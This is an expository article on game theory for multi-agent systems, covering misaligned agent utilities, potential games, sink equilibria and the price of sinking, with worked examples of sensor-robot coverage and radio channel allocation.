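# Misaligned agent utilities in multi-agent games, and why a common-interest design is often ruled out

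## Global objectives, agents' own utilities, and where learning settles

A multi-agent system is a collection of decision-makers, or agents, whose choices jointly determine an outcome. The agents may be robots surveying a forest, drivers picking a road, companies routing internet traffic or software assistants acting for different people. Often somebody can score the outcome for the whole system, for instance by how much of the forest the robots cover. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, is the usual way to describe such systems. Engineers and computer scientists use it to predict what the agents will end up doing and to choose what each agent should pursue. But agents frequently act on measures of their own, which differ from the score for the whole system.

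### The model

*Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) models a system of n agents, each with a set of options. A joint choice, written a, lists one option for every agent. The global objective W, also called welfare, assigns a number W(a) of zero or more to each joint choice, and the optimum is the joint choice with the highest number. Konda and colleagues assume that limits on computation, information, administration or communication prevent a central computer from finding the optimum and dictating it to every agent. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, gives scale and privacy as the usual obstacles. Each agent therefore chooses for itself.

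What it chooses depends on its utility U_i, the function that agent i itself tries to maximise. The utility depends on the whole joint choice, because what the others do affects how well agent i fares. A designer is whoever can shape the agents' utilities, information, payments or rules, within limits. An engineer programming a team of robots may be free to write their utilities outright, while a city government can at most add a toll to what drivers already care about. For a designer with a free hand the obvious move is a common-interest design, which gives every agent the global objective as its utility:

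U_i(a) = W(a) for every agent i and every joint choice a.

Common interest requires that all agents rank all outcomes identically, so similar aims are not enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two people who both want a prize only one can win have symmetric objectives but opposed interests. It adds that common interest is rare among people, since teammates who want to win the match still care who scores, but easy to arrange among AI agents, because a developer can give them exactly the same goal.

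### Equilibria and how to grade them

It helps to split a joint choice into two parts, (x, r), where x is agent i's own option and r stands for the options of all the rest. A best response to r is an option x that makes U_i(x, r) as large as possible while r stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice at which every agent is already playing a best response, so that

U_i(x, r) ≥ U_i(y, r) for every agent i and every alternative option y.

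At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching alone, though two agents might both gain by switching together. An equilibrium is pure if every agent settles on a single option and mixed if some agents randomise. Below, "equilibrium" means a pure one unless stated otherwise.

A game can have several equilibria of very different quality, and two ratios grade them against the optimum:

price of anarchy = (lowest W at any equilibrium) / (highest W at any joint choice)

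price of stability = (highest W at any equilibrium) / (highest W at any joint choice)

Both ratios are at most 1 when W measures a benefit. Research on traffic and networks usually measures costs instead, so the worst equilibrium has the highest cost and both ratios are at least 1. The price of anarchy gives a guarantee that holds even if the designer cannot influence which equilibrium the agents reach. The price of stability matters when someone can influence this. *An $H_{n/2}$ Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2014), on the design of shared networks, notes that a central authority can suggest the best equilibrium to the players, and no player then wants to deviate from it.

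### Two agents, two options

Suppose that two agents each choose A or B, and that W takes these values:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0 | 4 |

Under a common-interest design, (A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria, because an agent that switches alone reduces the shared utility to 0, from 10 at (A, A) or from 4 at (B, B). The worse equilibrium yields 4 and the better one 10, so the price of anarchy is 0.4 and the price of stability is 1.

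Now let agent 1 collect a private bonus of 11 whenever it chooses B, while agent 2 keeps W as its utility. If agent 2 chooses A, agent 1 gets 10 from A and 0 + 11 = 11 from B. If agent 2 chooses B, agent 1 gets 0 from A and 4 + 11 = 15 from B. So agent 1 chooses B whatever happens, agent 2 does best to match it, and (B, B) is the only equilibrium left. Both ratios are now 0.4. An authority that suggested (A, A) would achieve nothing, since agent 1 would leave at once. (The loss depends on W leaving the bonus out. If the bonus counted towards welfare, (B, B) would be worth 15 and would be the optimum.)

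In both versions, agents that take turns to play best responses eventually stop moving, and they stop because both are potential games. A potential game is one in which a single function, the potential φ, tracks every agent's gains from its own moves. In the exact form,

φ(x, r) − φ(y, r) = U_i(x, r) − U_i(y, r) for every agent i.

Any move that raises the mover's utility raises the potential φ by the same amount. Because there are finitely many joint choices, φ cannot rise forever, so the moves end at an equilibrium. With common interest, φ is W itself. With the bonus, φ is W plus 11 wherever agent 1 chooses B, which gives 10 at (A, A) and 15 at (B, B). Each move that benefits the mover still raises φ, but φ is no longer welfare, so the move can lower W.

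### When best responses never stop

If we drop the bonus, agent 1 again maximises W. If we also give agent 2 the utility −W, as if it were a saboteur, the game has no pure equilibrium, so both prices above are undefined. At (A, A), agent 2 gains by switching to B. At (A, B), agent 1 gains by switching to B as well. At (B, B), agent 2 gains by switching back to A, and at (B, A), agent 1 gains by doing the same, which returns them to (A, A).

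In the process that Konda and colleagues study, one agent, chosen at random with equal odds, plays a best response at each step. At each point of the cycle, one agent would gain by switching and the other would not, so play advances with probability one half and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, the agents therefore spend a quarter of their time at each of the four joint choices, and average welfare is (10 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 3.5.

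This cycle is a sink equilibrium, a concept Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced in 2005. A sink equilibrium is a set of joint choices that best responses can enter but never leave, and within which they can lead from any joint choice to any other, together with the long-run share of time spent on each. A pure Nash equilibrium in which any agent would lose by deviating alone is a sink with one member. Every finite game has at least one sink, and as *On the complexity of Nash dynamics and Sink Equilibria* (2009) records, random best responses reach one with probability one. The price of sinking is therefore a natural replacement for the price of anarchy. It is the average welfare in the worst sink divided by the optimal welfare, which is 0.35 in the sabotage game.

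The sabotage game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent chooses A with probability 2/7. Expected welfare there is 20/7, or about 2.9, compared with 3.5 for the cycle, so judging the game by its Nash equilibrium would understate welfare on the cycle. The gap can be much larger in other games. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) recount a result by Robert Kleinberg and colleagues on a family of three-agent games in which payoffs along a six-step cycle exceed those at the Nash equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor.

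How much time agents spend at each point depends on the learning rule, which is how an agent changes its choice in response to what has happened. One rule is best response to the others' current choices. Under fictitious play, an agent responds to the others' whole past record. Under the replicator dynamic, it shifts weight smoothly towards options that do better than its current average. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play need not reach a Nash equilibrium, using a game with three options per player in which play spirals out to a six-step cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle that forms a sink equilibrium is stable under both the replicator dynamic and a continuous version of best response. In four-step cycles like the one above, agents using fictitious play keep circling, but the share of time each spends on an option converges to that option's probability in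 the mixed equilibrium. In the sabotage game, the share of time on A is 2/7, compared with one half under random turn-taking.

Sinks are a less certain guide to where agents settle for learning rules in general. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can*, study a broad family of rules in which agents react smoothly to accumulated payoffs. They show that the pure joint choices in any stable outcome must form a set that no agent can profitably leave by changing only its own choice, a property that sinks have. But a set with this property need not be stable. In a three-agent game they construct, learners that start arbitrarily close to such a set still drift away. The direction of each agent's preferences therefore narrows down where learning can settle, but the sizes of the payoffs can also matter.

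### Different utilities and misaligned ones

The bonus and the sabotage both made a utility differ from W, and both did harm. Difference alone is harmless as far as best responses go. Agent i controls only its own option x, so all that bears on its best response is how U_i orders its options against each r. A utility is misaligned if it sometimes gets that order wrong, that is, if for some r there are options x and y such that

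W(x, r) > W(y, r) but U_i(y, r) > U_i(x, r).

Cutting agent 1's bonus from 11 to 9 removes the misalignment, even though its utility still differs from W. If the other agent chooses A, agent 1 gets 10 from A and 9 from B, so it chooses A. If the other agent chooses B, agent 1 gets 0 from A and 13 from B, so it chooses B. Each choice also maximizes W given the other agent's action, and both matches are equilibria again. A utility of −W would reverse both comparisons. A bonus of 11 reverses only the first, but that is enough to stop the better match, where both agents choose A, from being an equilibrium.

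The best-known utility that differs from W without being misaligned is the marginal contribution, which is the global objective minus what it would be without the agent:

M_i(x, r) = W(x, r) − W(∅, r),

where ∅ means that agent i is absent. The second term does not depend on what agent i chooses, so it cancels whenever the agent compares two of its options:

M_i(x, r) − M_i(y, r) = W(x, r) − W(y, r).

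That line proves that marginal contribution ranks an agent's own options exactly as W does, and that the resulting game is a potential game with W as its potential. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, use a slightly more general version that subtracts the welfare the team would have if the agent took some fixed default option. With A as the default, agent 1's utility in the example is 0 at (A, A), 0 at (A, B), −10 at (B, A) and 4 at (B, B). These values look little like W's, but the gap between agent 1's options is still 10 in favour of A when agent 2 chooses A, and 4 in favour of B when agent 2 chooses B.

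An agent's marginal contribution to the global utility W is called the difference reward in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) lists it under its older name, wonderful life utility. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call a system "factored" if every agent's private utility ranks that agent's moves in the same order as W does, and they note that subtracting any function of the other agents' choices from W preserves this property. Best responses, and therefore equilibria, are the same as when every agent's utility is W itself. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) uses this equivalence to obtain the price of anarchy of a common-interest design by calculating it for marginal contributions.

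However, subtraction cannot correct a utility that was already wrong. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) shows that the same operation leaves every best response unchanged for an arbitrary utility, so an agent with a bonus of 11 for choosing B would still choose B.

### Why a shared utility is not enough

Even with perfectly aligned utilities, the agents in the first version of the example may end up at (B, B). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that if all agents share one utility, every optimum is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be worse than the optimum. The first part holds because an agent that could gain by leaving an optimum would raise the common value above its maximum. For the second, suppose two agents each earn 0 if both choose the first option, K if both choose the second, and −P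 if they differ. Both choosing the first option is an equilibrium for any positive P, and the loss grows with K, which can be arbitrarily large.

The agents' interests don't conflict in such a game. They are stuck because two agents would have to change their actions at the same time to improve the outcome, and a best response changes only one agent's action. In Tumer and Wolpert's geometric description, a point can be the highest along each agent's own axis and still be lower than another point reached by moving diagonally.

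Learning from experience can also lead agents to the poor equilibrium in the first place. This can happen if the example includes a third option, C, which yields 0 when the partner chooses B and −12 otherwise. Early in training, a partner chooses more or less at random, so A earns an average of (10 + 0 − 12) / 3, or about −0.7, while B earns (0 + 4 + 0) / 3, or about 1.3. Each agent therefore learns to favour B, and both are playing it by the time they explore less. Garrido-Merchán describes this pattern, known as relative overgeneralisation, as a pull towards the option that is safe when a partner may err.

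Agents trained separately may share a goal but fail to coordinate because they lack a common convention for reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling right for emergency vehicles, and another on a convention of pulling left. When paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experimenters deliberately gave the agents conflicting conventions, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen in practice.

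One way to escape a poor equilibrium is to let agents move together. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) examines teams that divide resources among themselves. Maximising the shared objective, W, guarantees these teams only half of the optimum when agents move individually, but all of it when the whole team can move together. The paper also finds that a utility deliberately different from W can raise the guarantee for individual moves, though improving the worst equilibrium this way can make the best one worse.

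Noise can also get agents out of a worse joint choice. Under log-linear learning, which Brown and colleagues analyse, the agent whose turn it is chooses option x with probability proportional to e^(βU_i(x, r)). It nearly always picks a best response when β is large, but often errs when β is small. In a potential game whose potential is W, the long-run share of time the agents spend at joint choices that maximise W approaches 1 as β grows. In the two-option example with common interest, they are at (A, A) more than 99 per cent of the time even at β = 1.

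However, the long run may be very long. At (B, B), an agent with β = 1 tries A on about 1.8 per cent of its turns, which is often enough for the guarantee to be useful. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the chance falls below one in 10^17, and the guarantee is useless in any run of realistic length.

Best responses depend only on the order of payoffs, but with noise their sizes matter too. The bonus of 9 left every best response unchanged, yet the game's potential is 10 at (A, A) and 4 + 9 = 13 at (B, B), so log-linear learning with little noise favours the worse match. Any bonus above 6 has this effect. Marginal contribution avoids it because it preserves the gaps between values of W as well as their order.

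### What rules out a common-interest design

Despite these weaknesses, a common-interest design makes the optimum an equilibrium, but designers often cannot use one. Konda and colleagues, who bound the loss when utilities differ only slightly from W, attribute such differences to "operational or design constraints". Agents may have to estimate the global objective and arrive at different estimates. They may also see too little of what the others do to evaluate it. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) allows for agents that are blind or isolated. In a large team, the shared score may vary so much with everyone else's choices that no agent can learn from it how its own choice affected the score, a problem Tumer and Wolpert raise with shared rewards. People have their own preferences, which a planner cannot replace. Firms set policies to suit their own business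 and may keep them private. An AI agent may have a duty to one user among many, and Hammond and colleagues expect agents that are faithful to different users to compete as well as cooperate, much as the users do.

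## Sensor and radio teams whose members estimate the goal differently

An engineer may be unable to give every robot in a team the same goal, because the goal contains quantities that nobody knows in advance. For example, robots that monitor wildlife should watch the most valuable parts of a forest, but the value of each part depends on what lives there, which each robot learns only in the field, with its own sensors. Each robot then maximises its own estimate of the global objective W, and the estimates differ. Konda and colleagues analyse this case and a similar one in radio.

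In the monitoring problem, n robots share a region divided into segments, each with a true value. Each robot chooses a set of segments within its reach. W is the total true value of the segments that at least one robot covers, so a second robot on the same segment adds nothing. Robot i has only an estimate of each value, which Konda and colleagues draw from a normal distribution around the true value, possibly with a bias. Its utility U_i is the total of its own estimates over all the segments the team covers, so the robots' utilities differ only because their estimates do.

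In the radio problem, n transmitters share a few channels. Transmitters on the same channel interfere with each other, some pairs more strongly than others. W is the interference the team avoids, measured by adding up the interference strengths of all pairs on different channels. Each transmitter's estimate of a strength can be anywhere from α to 1/α times the true value, where α is at most 1.

The obvious remedy is for the agents to pool their estimates and average them. They would then share one utility again, and their best responses would settle. But pooling requires agents to communicate and be willing to disclose what they know, and Konda and colleagues count privacy of information among the operational concerns a designer must respect. They instead study how much a team loses if it leaves the estimates as they are.

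Their measure of the disagreement is a number β between 0 and 1. (In the formula for log-linear learning above, β stood for something else. From here on it means misalignment.) A game is β-arithmetically misaligned if, for every agent i and every joint choice a,

|U_i(a) − W(a)| ≤ βW(a),

and β-geometrically misaligned if

1 − β ≤ U_i(a)/W(a) ≤ 1/(1 − β).

At β = 0, both conditions reduce to a common-interest design. The arithmetic condition suits the robots, and the geometric condition suits the radios, where β = 1 − α. Neither condition depends on why the utilities differ, so both also cover utilities that a designer has deliberately altered.

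### A cycle that costs nothing

Two robots choose among four segments, A, B, C and D, each truly worth 1. Robot 1 can cover {A, D} or {B, C}, and robot 2 can cover {A, B} or {C, D}. Robot 1 estimates B and D at 1.1 and the others at 1. Robot 2 estimates A and C at 1.1 and the others at 1. Whatever they choose, their sets share exactly one segment, so the team covers three of the four.

| Robot 1 covers | Robot 2 covers | Left out | U_1 | U_2 | Who gains by switching |
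|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | A, B | C | 3.2 | 3.1 | Robot 2 |
| A, D | C, D | B | 3.1 | 3.2 | Robot 1 |
| B, C | C, D | A | 3.2 | 3.1 | Robot 2 |
| B, C | A, B | D | 3.1 | 3.2 | Robot 1 |

Each row leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first, so the switching never ends. Robot 2 would rather leave out B than C, robot 1 would rather leave out A than B, and so on. Each switch gains the robot that makes it 0.1 by its own estimate. The four joint choices form a sink equilibrium, and no pure Nash equilibrium exists.

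*Preference graphs* (2025) proves that each sink has exactly one long-run distribution under random best responses, so the average welfare in a sink, which is used to calculate the price of sinking, is well defined. Here W is 3 in every row and 3 is also the optimum, so the price of sinking is 1. The robots lose only some wasted movement, which W does not count. Their utilities are not misaligned by the test given earlier, because the true values tie and neither robot ever prefers a truly worse option, but the robots break the ties in incompatible ways.

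The cycle lowers the team's average W if A is really worth 1.04 and the estimates stay the same. Robot 1 still abandons A when robot 2 covers {C, D}, but doing so is now a mistake. The team then spends a quarter of its time at W = 3 and the rest at W = 3.04, so the average is 3.03 and the price of sinking is about 0.997.

### From smoothness to a guarantee

For larger teams nobody can list the joint choices like this, and Konda and colleagues look for a guarantee that avoids doing so. They start from smoothness, a standard tool for bounding the price of anarchy. Let o be an optimal joint choice, o_i agent i's part of it, and r_i the options of all agents except i at the joint choice a. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every a,

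Σ_i [U_i(a) − U_i(o_i, r_i)] ≤ μW(a) − λW(o).

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would lose by switching, on its own, to its part of the optimum. At a Nash equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so every term is at least zero. The right-hand side must then be at least zero too, which gives W(a)/W(o) ≥ λ/μ.

Coverage with a shared utility satisfies the inequality with λ = 1 and μ = 2. If robot i switches to o_i, the team gains at least the segments of o_i that nobody covers at a. Summed over all robots, these gains total at least W(o) − W(a). The team also loses the segments that only robot i was covering, and these losses total at most W(a). The net gain is therefore at least W(o) − 2W(a), which is the smoothness inequality with its signs reversed. The price of anarchy is then at least one half, and it can equal one half. Suppose robot 1 can cover A or B, each worth 1, while robot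 2 can cover A or nothing of value. If robot 1 covers A and robot 2 covers nothing of value, neither robot gains by moving alone, and the team gets 1 when it could have 2.

The main theorem extends this to utilities that differ from W, provided every best response is unique. Here b_i is agent i's best response to r_i, and E is the average over the long-run distribution of a sink. The proof for arithmetic misalignment has five steps.

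1. In the long run, one more move leaves average welfare unchanged. The next mover is equally likely to be any agent, so E Σ_i [W(a) − W(b_i, r_i)] = 0.
2. Replace W by U_i in both terms. Each replacement is off by at most βW(o), so E Σ_i [U_i(a) − U_i(b_i, r_i)] + 2βnW(o) ≥ 0.
3. A best response is worth at least as much to the agent as its part of the optimum. Putting o_i in place of b_i can therefore only raise the left-hand side.
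4. Replace U_i by W again, at the same cost as before: E Σ_i [W(a) − W(o_i, r_i)] + 4βnW(o) ≥ 0.
5. Apply smoothness, with the λ and μ of the common-interest design: μE[W(a)] − λW(o) + 4βnW(o) ≥ 0.

Rearranging gives

price of sinking ≥ (λ − 4βn)/μ,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. For coverage with β = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.40 for 5 robots and 0.30 for 10. With 25 robots it has vanished, although no robot is ever wrong about W by more than one per cent.

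Random errors make the requirement even stricter. Konda and colleagues calculate an expected β for the monitoring problem that is proportional to the number of segments. If the errors are unbiased, it is about 0.8 times the number of segments times the standard deviation of an estimate as a fraction of the true value. For five robots and ten segments, that standard deviation must stay below about 0.6 per cent for the theorem to guarantee anything, and few instruments for counting animals are that precise.

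For the radios, the geometric version of the proof gives

price of sinking ≥ (1 − β)²λ / [(1 − β)²μ + (1 − (1 − β)²)n].

(The published formula omits the factor (1 − β)² from the numerator, but the proof produces it.) With two channels, λ = 1 and μ = 3. If α = 0.9, the bound is 0.19 for 10 transmitters and 0.04 for 100. This bound also shrinks as the team grows, but it never reaches zero.

### Why the bound is so loose

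In the cycling example, each utility is off by at most 0.2 and W is 3, so β is about 0.067. The theorem then guarantees a ratio of at least (1 − 4 × 0.067 × 2)/2, or about 0.23. The true ratio is 1, because every joint choice is optimal. Much of this gap would remain even if the estimates were exact, since λ and μ have to hold for the worst coverage problem and the bound at β = 0 is only 0.5.

The rest comes from the proof's error allowance of 4βW(o) per agent. That is 0.8 here, whereas each robot misjudges the difference between its options by only 0.1. Going straight from step 1 to step 4 halves the loss: W(b_i, r_i) ≥ U_i(b_i, r_i) − βW(o) ≥ U_i(o_i, r_i) − βW(o) ≥ W(o_i, r_i) − 2βW(o). The guarantee becomes (λ − 2βn)/μ, which is 0.25 for 25 robots at β = 0.01.

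A deeper problem is that β measures errors in the level of a utility, while best responses depend only on differences in utility between choices. A robot that overestimates the value of every segment by ten per cent has β = 0.1 but still chooses correctly. The proof also counts each robot's errors about the whole forest, including segments that other robots cover regardless of what it does. Konda and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the worst deviation at every joint choice, that most natural games are not like this, and that the next task is to find tighter guarantees.

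For coverage, a tighter guarantee follows if one looks only at what each robot adds. Suppose no robot misjudges any segment by more than a fraction ε. A robot adds the segments that it alone covers, and its best response maximises its own estimate of that addition. The true addition is therefore at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) times what o_i would have added. Over the whole team, the parts of the optimum would add at least W(o) − W(a), and the current options add at most W(a). By step 1, best responses add as much on average as current options do. Hence

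E[W(a)] ≥ (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) × (W(o) − E[W(a)]),

which rearranges to a price of sinking of at least (1 − ε)/2. Errors of up to ten per cent lower the guarantee from 0.50 to 0.45, for a team of any size. (Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so ε has to cover the largest one in the team, which creeps upwards as the number of estimates grows.)

The same reasoning works for radios with two channels. A transmitter's best response avoids at least α² times as much interference as the other channel would, and the two amounts add up to all the interference involving that transmitter, so it avoids at least α²/(1 + α²) of the total. By step 1, that share carries over to average welfare, so with α = 0.9 the price of sinking is at least about 0.45, however many transmitters there are. In both problems, modest disagreement about the estimates therefore reduces welfare only slightly in the worst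 case, and the dependence on n comes from the general method.

### Cycles that cost nearly everything

Konda and colleagues prove that smoothness alone guarantees nothing about sinks. For any μ > λ ≥ 0, there is a (λ, μ)-smooth game with a single sink and a price of sinking of zero. In their construction, two agents have three options each, and W reaches its maximum of 1 when both choose their first. Each agent gains a little by switching to its second option. The agents then cycle through the four combinations of second and third options, where W is 0. At every point of the cycle one agent gets λ and the other −2λ, while returning to the first option would give either of them 0. The left-hand side of the smoothness inequality is then λ − 2λ = −λ, which exactly meets the bound for W(a) = 0 and W(o) = 1. At an equilibrium every term in that sum is at least zero, but on a cycle one agent's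 large shortfall can outweigh the other's gain, so the inequality can hold even when welfare is zero.

Agents that accept any improvement, not just the best one, do slightly better. Every sink of this better-response process contains at least one joint choice worth λ/μ of the optimum. In the game above, the agent losing 2λ will sometimes return to its first option, which raises W for a while. But the result does not limit how rarely the agents reach such a joint choice, so it gives no bound on the average.

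*Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) describes a game in which each of n agents has one responsible option and several selfish ones. W is the number of responsible agents, plus 2 if any agent is selfish. Responsible agents earn 1 each. A rule that depends on everyone's choices picks one winner from the selfish agents, who earns 2 while the other selfish agents earn nothing. Whatever the others choose, each agent has a selfish option that would make it the winner.

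A given selfish option rarely wins against opponents who randomise, so most agents act responsibly in a mixed Nash equilibrium. The expected value of welfare W is then at least n, and the optimum is n + 1. But an agent that sees the others' current choices can always pick the winning selfish option, and that is always its best response. Soon all the agents are selfish and W stays at 2. With nine agents, the price of anarchy is at least 0.9 and the price of sinking is 0.2. A variant with a smaller prize brings the price of sinking close to 1/n.

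That game is a valid-utility game, which means that W has diminishing returns, each agent's utility is at least its marginal contribution, and the utilities add up to no more than W. Goemans and colleagues prove that the price of sinking in this class is never below 1/(n + 1), so their example is nearly the worst possible. If each utility exactly equals the marginal contribution, the game is a potential game, the only sinks are pure equilibria, and the guarantee is again one half. The selfish agents' utilities leave out the harm that each agent does to the others. When a noisy sensor moves, it overlooks harm only as large as its error, and the two bounds derived above depend on that.

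### Finding the sink

The sinks are easy to compute directly, without the bounds, when the payoffs for every joint choice are written out in a table. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) gives a method whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of that table. But the table grows exponentially with the size of the team. Thirty robots with two options each have more than a billion joint choices.

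Large games are usually described compactly, for example by a map and a list of each robot's reach. For several classes of games described this way, including valid-utility games, *On the complexity of Nash dynamics and Sink Equilibria* shows that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given joint choice belongs to a sink, or whether a game has any sink other than a pure equilibrium. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and researchers expect them to take exponential time in the worst case. The proof constructs games whose best responses simulate a computer program step by step, so that a joint choice keeps recurring exactly when the program runs forever. Alex Fabrikant and Christos Papadimitriou had earlier found the same hardness in a model of internet routing, where oscillating routes are a practical concern.

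Even when a sink is known, agents may take too long to reach it for it to matter. Goemans and colleagues show that in some valid-utility games, there are joint choices from which every best-response path to a sink is exponentially long. The order of moves can also make a difference, which gives a designer who controls it another thing to adjust. In *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, a random agent moves at each step, whereas *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities* (2025) defines the price of sinking for a game together with a fixed rule for who moves next.

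### Games close to a potential game

Another approach is to measure how far a game is from a potential game, in which best responses settle. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) define the distance δ between two games as the largest difference, across all agents and all switches an agent can make, between the gain from a switch in one game and the gain from the same switch in the other. Adding a constant to a utility doesn't change δ, so a robot whose only error is optimism about segments it cannot influence doesn't increase the distance. The nearest potential game can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers handle well if the game is small enough to write out.

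Closeness to a potential game matters because, in general, a small change in payoffs can make a process cycle when it would otherwise settle. Candogan and colleagues give an example with a two-agent game that is not near a potential game either before or after the change. Lowering a single payoff from just above zero to just below it creates a cycle, and one of the moves in that cycle raises the payoff of the agent making it by 2.

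In a game close to a potential game, agents can gain only a little at each step of a best-response cycle. In a potential game, the movers' gains around any closed path add up to zero. In a game at distance δ from a potential game, the gain at each step can differ by at most δ, so the gains around a closed path of N steps add up to at most Nδ. No gain is negative on a cycle of best responses, so no single gain exceeds Nδ. If the game has h joint choices, N is at most h. Best responses therefore end up among joint choices at which no agent can gain more than δh by switching. The cycling robots gain 0.1 at each of four steps. These gains would have to add up to zero in a potential game, so δ is exactly 0.1. The theorem limits any gain to 0.4, four times the actual gain.

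Candogan and colleagues prove similar results for two other learning rules:

- Under logit response, their name for log-linear learning, the agents spend nearly all their time, as the noise vanishes, at joint choices whose potential is within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum.
- Under fictitious play, the record of past choices approaches a set of mixed joint choices. Their potential is at least the lowest found wherever no agent can gain more than Mδ by switching, M being the number of agents.

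The logit result is useful for teams because W can serve as the potential. For the cycling robots, it guarantees that W stays within 1.2 of its maximum of 3 in the long run, a ratio of at least 0.6, compared with 0.23 from the theorem on misalignment. But h grows even faster than the 4βn in that theorem. Twenty robots with two options each have over a million joint choices, so the result guarantees nothing unless δ is very small. Fictitious play avoids this problem because its limit depends on the number of agents rather than the number of joint choices.

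Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, express the distance as a score. They split the gains from switching into a part that some potential could produce and a harmonic part, which only circulates. Potentialness is the size of the first part divided by the sum of both sizes. The prisoner's dilemma scores 1, and matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to differ, scores 0.

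The experimenters generated a million random games for each number of agents and options. They ran a learning algorithm in which all agents simultaneously shift weight towards options that are doing well. The algorithm rarely converged in games scoring below 0.4 but mostly did in games scoring above 0.6. Average scores fell as games grew, which is discouraging for large teams with no special structure.

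Among auctions and contests in which bidders know what the prize is worth to each other, the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, scored lowest, and learning failed there. First-price auctions, second-price auctions and Tullock contests, in which the chance of winning is proportional to the bid, scored much higher, and the algorithm converged in all three. The first-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts, which suggests that the difficulty of learning an auction depends more on the rule for who wins than on the rule for what the winner pays. Bichler and colleagues also let the value of the prize vary and told each bidder only its own value. Scores rose, and the all-pay auction gained a pure equilibrium that the algorithm could find, so private information does not always make learning harder.

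Potentialness predicts whether play will converge, and it does not depend on W. The cycling robots score 0, like matching pennies, because all their gains circulate. As predicted, they never settle, yet they are at the optimum throughout. Players in a prisoner's dilemma score 1 and quickly settle on an outcome that is worse for both of them than mutual cooperation. The score also ignores the size of the gains. If the robots' errors were a hundred times smaller, the score would still be 0, although a difference in true values as small as the new errors would then be enough to raise it.

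### Learning rules that look for the best outcome

Some learning rules find good outcomes in games where best responses would not. Log-linear learning, the most familiar, requires agents that move one at a time and can work out what each of their options would earn against the others' current choices. It suits sensors with small errors, because W is then close to a potential. Its drawback is still the long wait at a poor equilibrium. An agent that would lose g by trying another option takes about e^(g/τ) turns to try it, where τ is the amount of noise (1/β in the earlier formula). More noise shortens the wait, but the team then makes mistakes more often.

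Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, use no potential function. Their agents don't communicate, and each sees only the payoff it has just received, not how that payoff arises. Each agent sometimes tries a new action and otherwise repeats its current one. In any finite game with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs free of special coincidences, the agents play the joint action with the highest total payoff a high percentage of the time. Menon and Baras (2013), in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, note that the original algorithm had no convergence guarantees and set out to supply them.

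Maximising the sum of payoffs is attractive for a team with noisy estimates, because that sum is the number of robots times their average estimate of W. A team that maximises it acts as if it had pooled its estimates, without exchanging any. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the average of 25 estimates is typically off by a fifth as much as a single estimate. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the robots share. Each robot also has to observe everything the team covers to compute the payoff it is supposed to learn from.

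The rule works only if every agent follows it. Robots from one workshop will follow it, but an agent with its own interests could often do better by playing a best response to the others. In *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems*, Pradelski and Young (2012) instead aim for the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, where no agent can gain by changing only its own action. This requires a game with a pure equilibrium, and the cycling robots' game has none.

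Rules that rely on experiments face the same trade-off as log-linear learning. Frequent experiments disturb a good outcome once the team has found it, and rare ones make the search slow. If k agents must experiment in the same round to leave a poor outcome, and each does so with probability p, the wait is about 1/p^k rounds. For three agents that each experiment one per cent of the time, the wait is about a million rounds.

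## Coverage teams that see only part of the system

Members of larger teams often don't know which segments the rest of the team is covering, whereas robots with noisy sensors know this and disagree only about what the forest contains. A drone watching one stretch of a wildfire sees only its own surroundings and perhaps its nearest neighbours. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, give the example of Blackjack, a US military programme for satellites that must coordinate in orbit because contact with the ground is slow and unreliable. Agents like these cannot work out the global objective W, because W depends on places and agents they know nothing about.

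### Utilities built from local knowledge

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study the simplest version. Each agent has a list of resources and picks one of them. W counts the value of each covered resource once, as it did for the robots. An agent knows the values on its own list and how many others are on each of those resources. It does not know the other agents' lists, or the value of anything it cannot pick itself. Its utility can therefore depend only on the value v of the resource it picks and the number j of agents there, itself included:

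U_i = v × f(j), with f(1) = 1.

The designer's task is to choose the function f, a job known as utility design.

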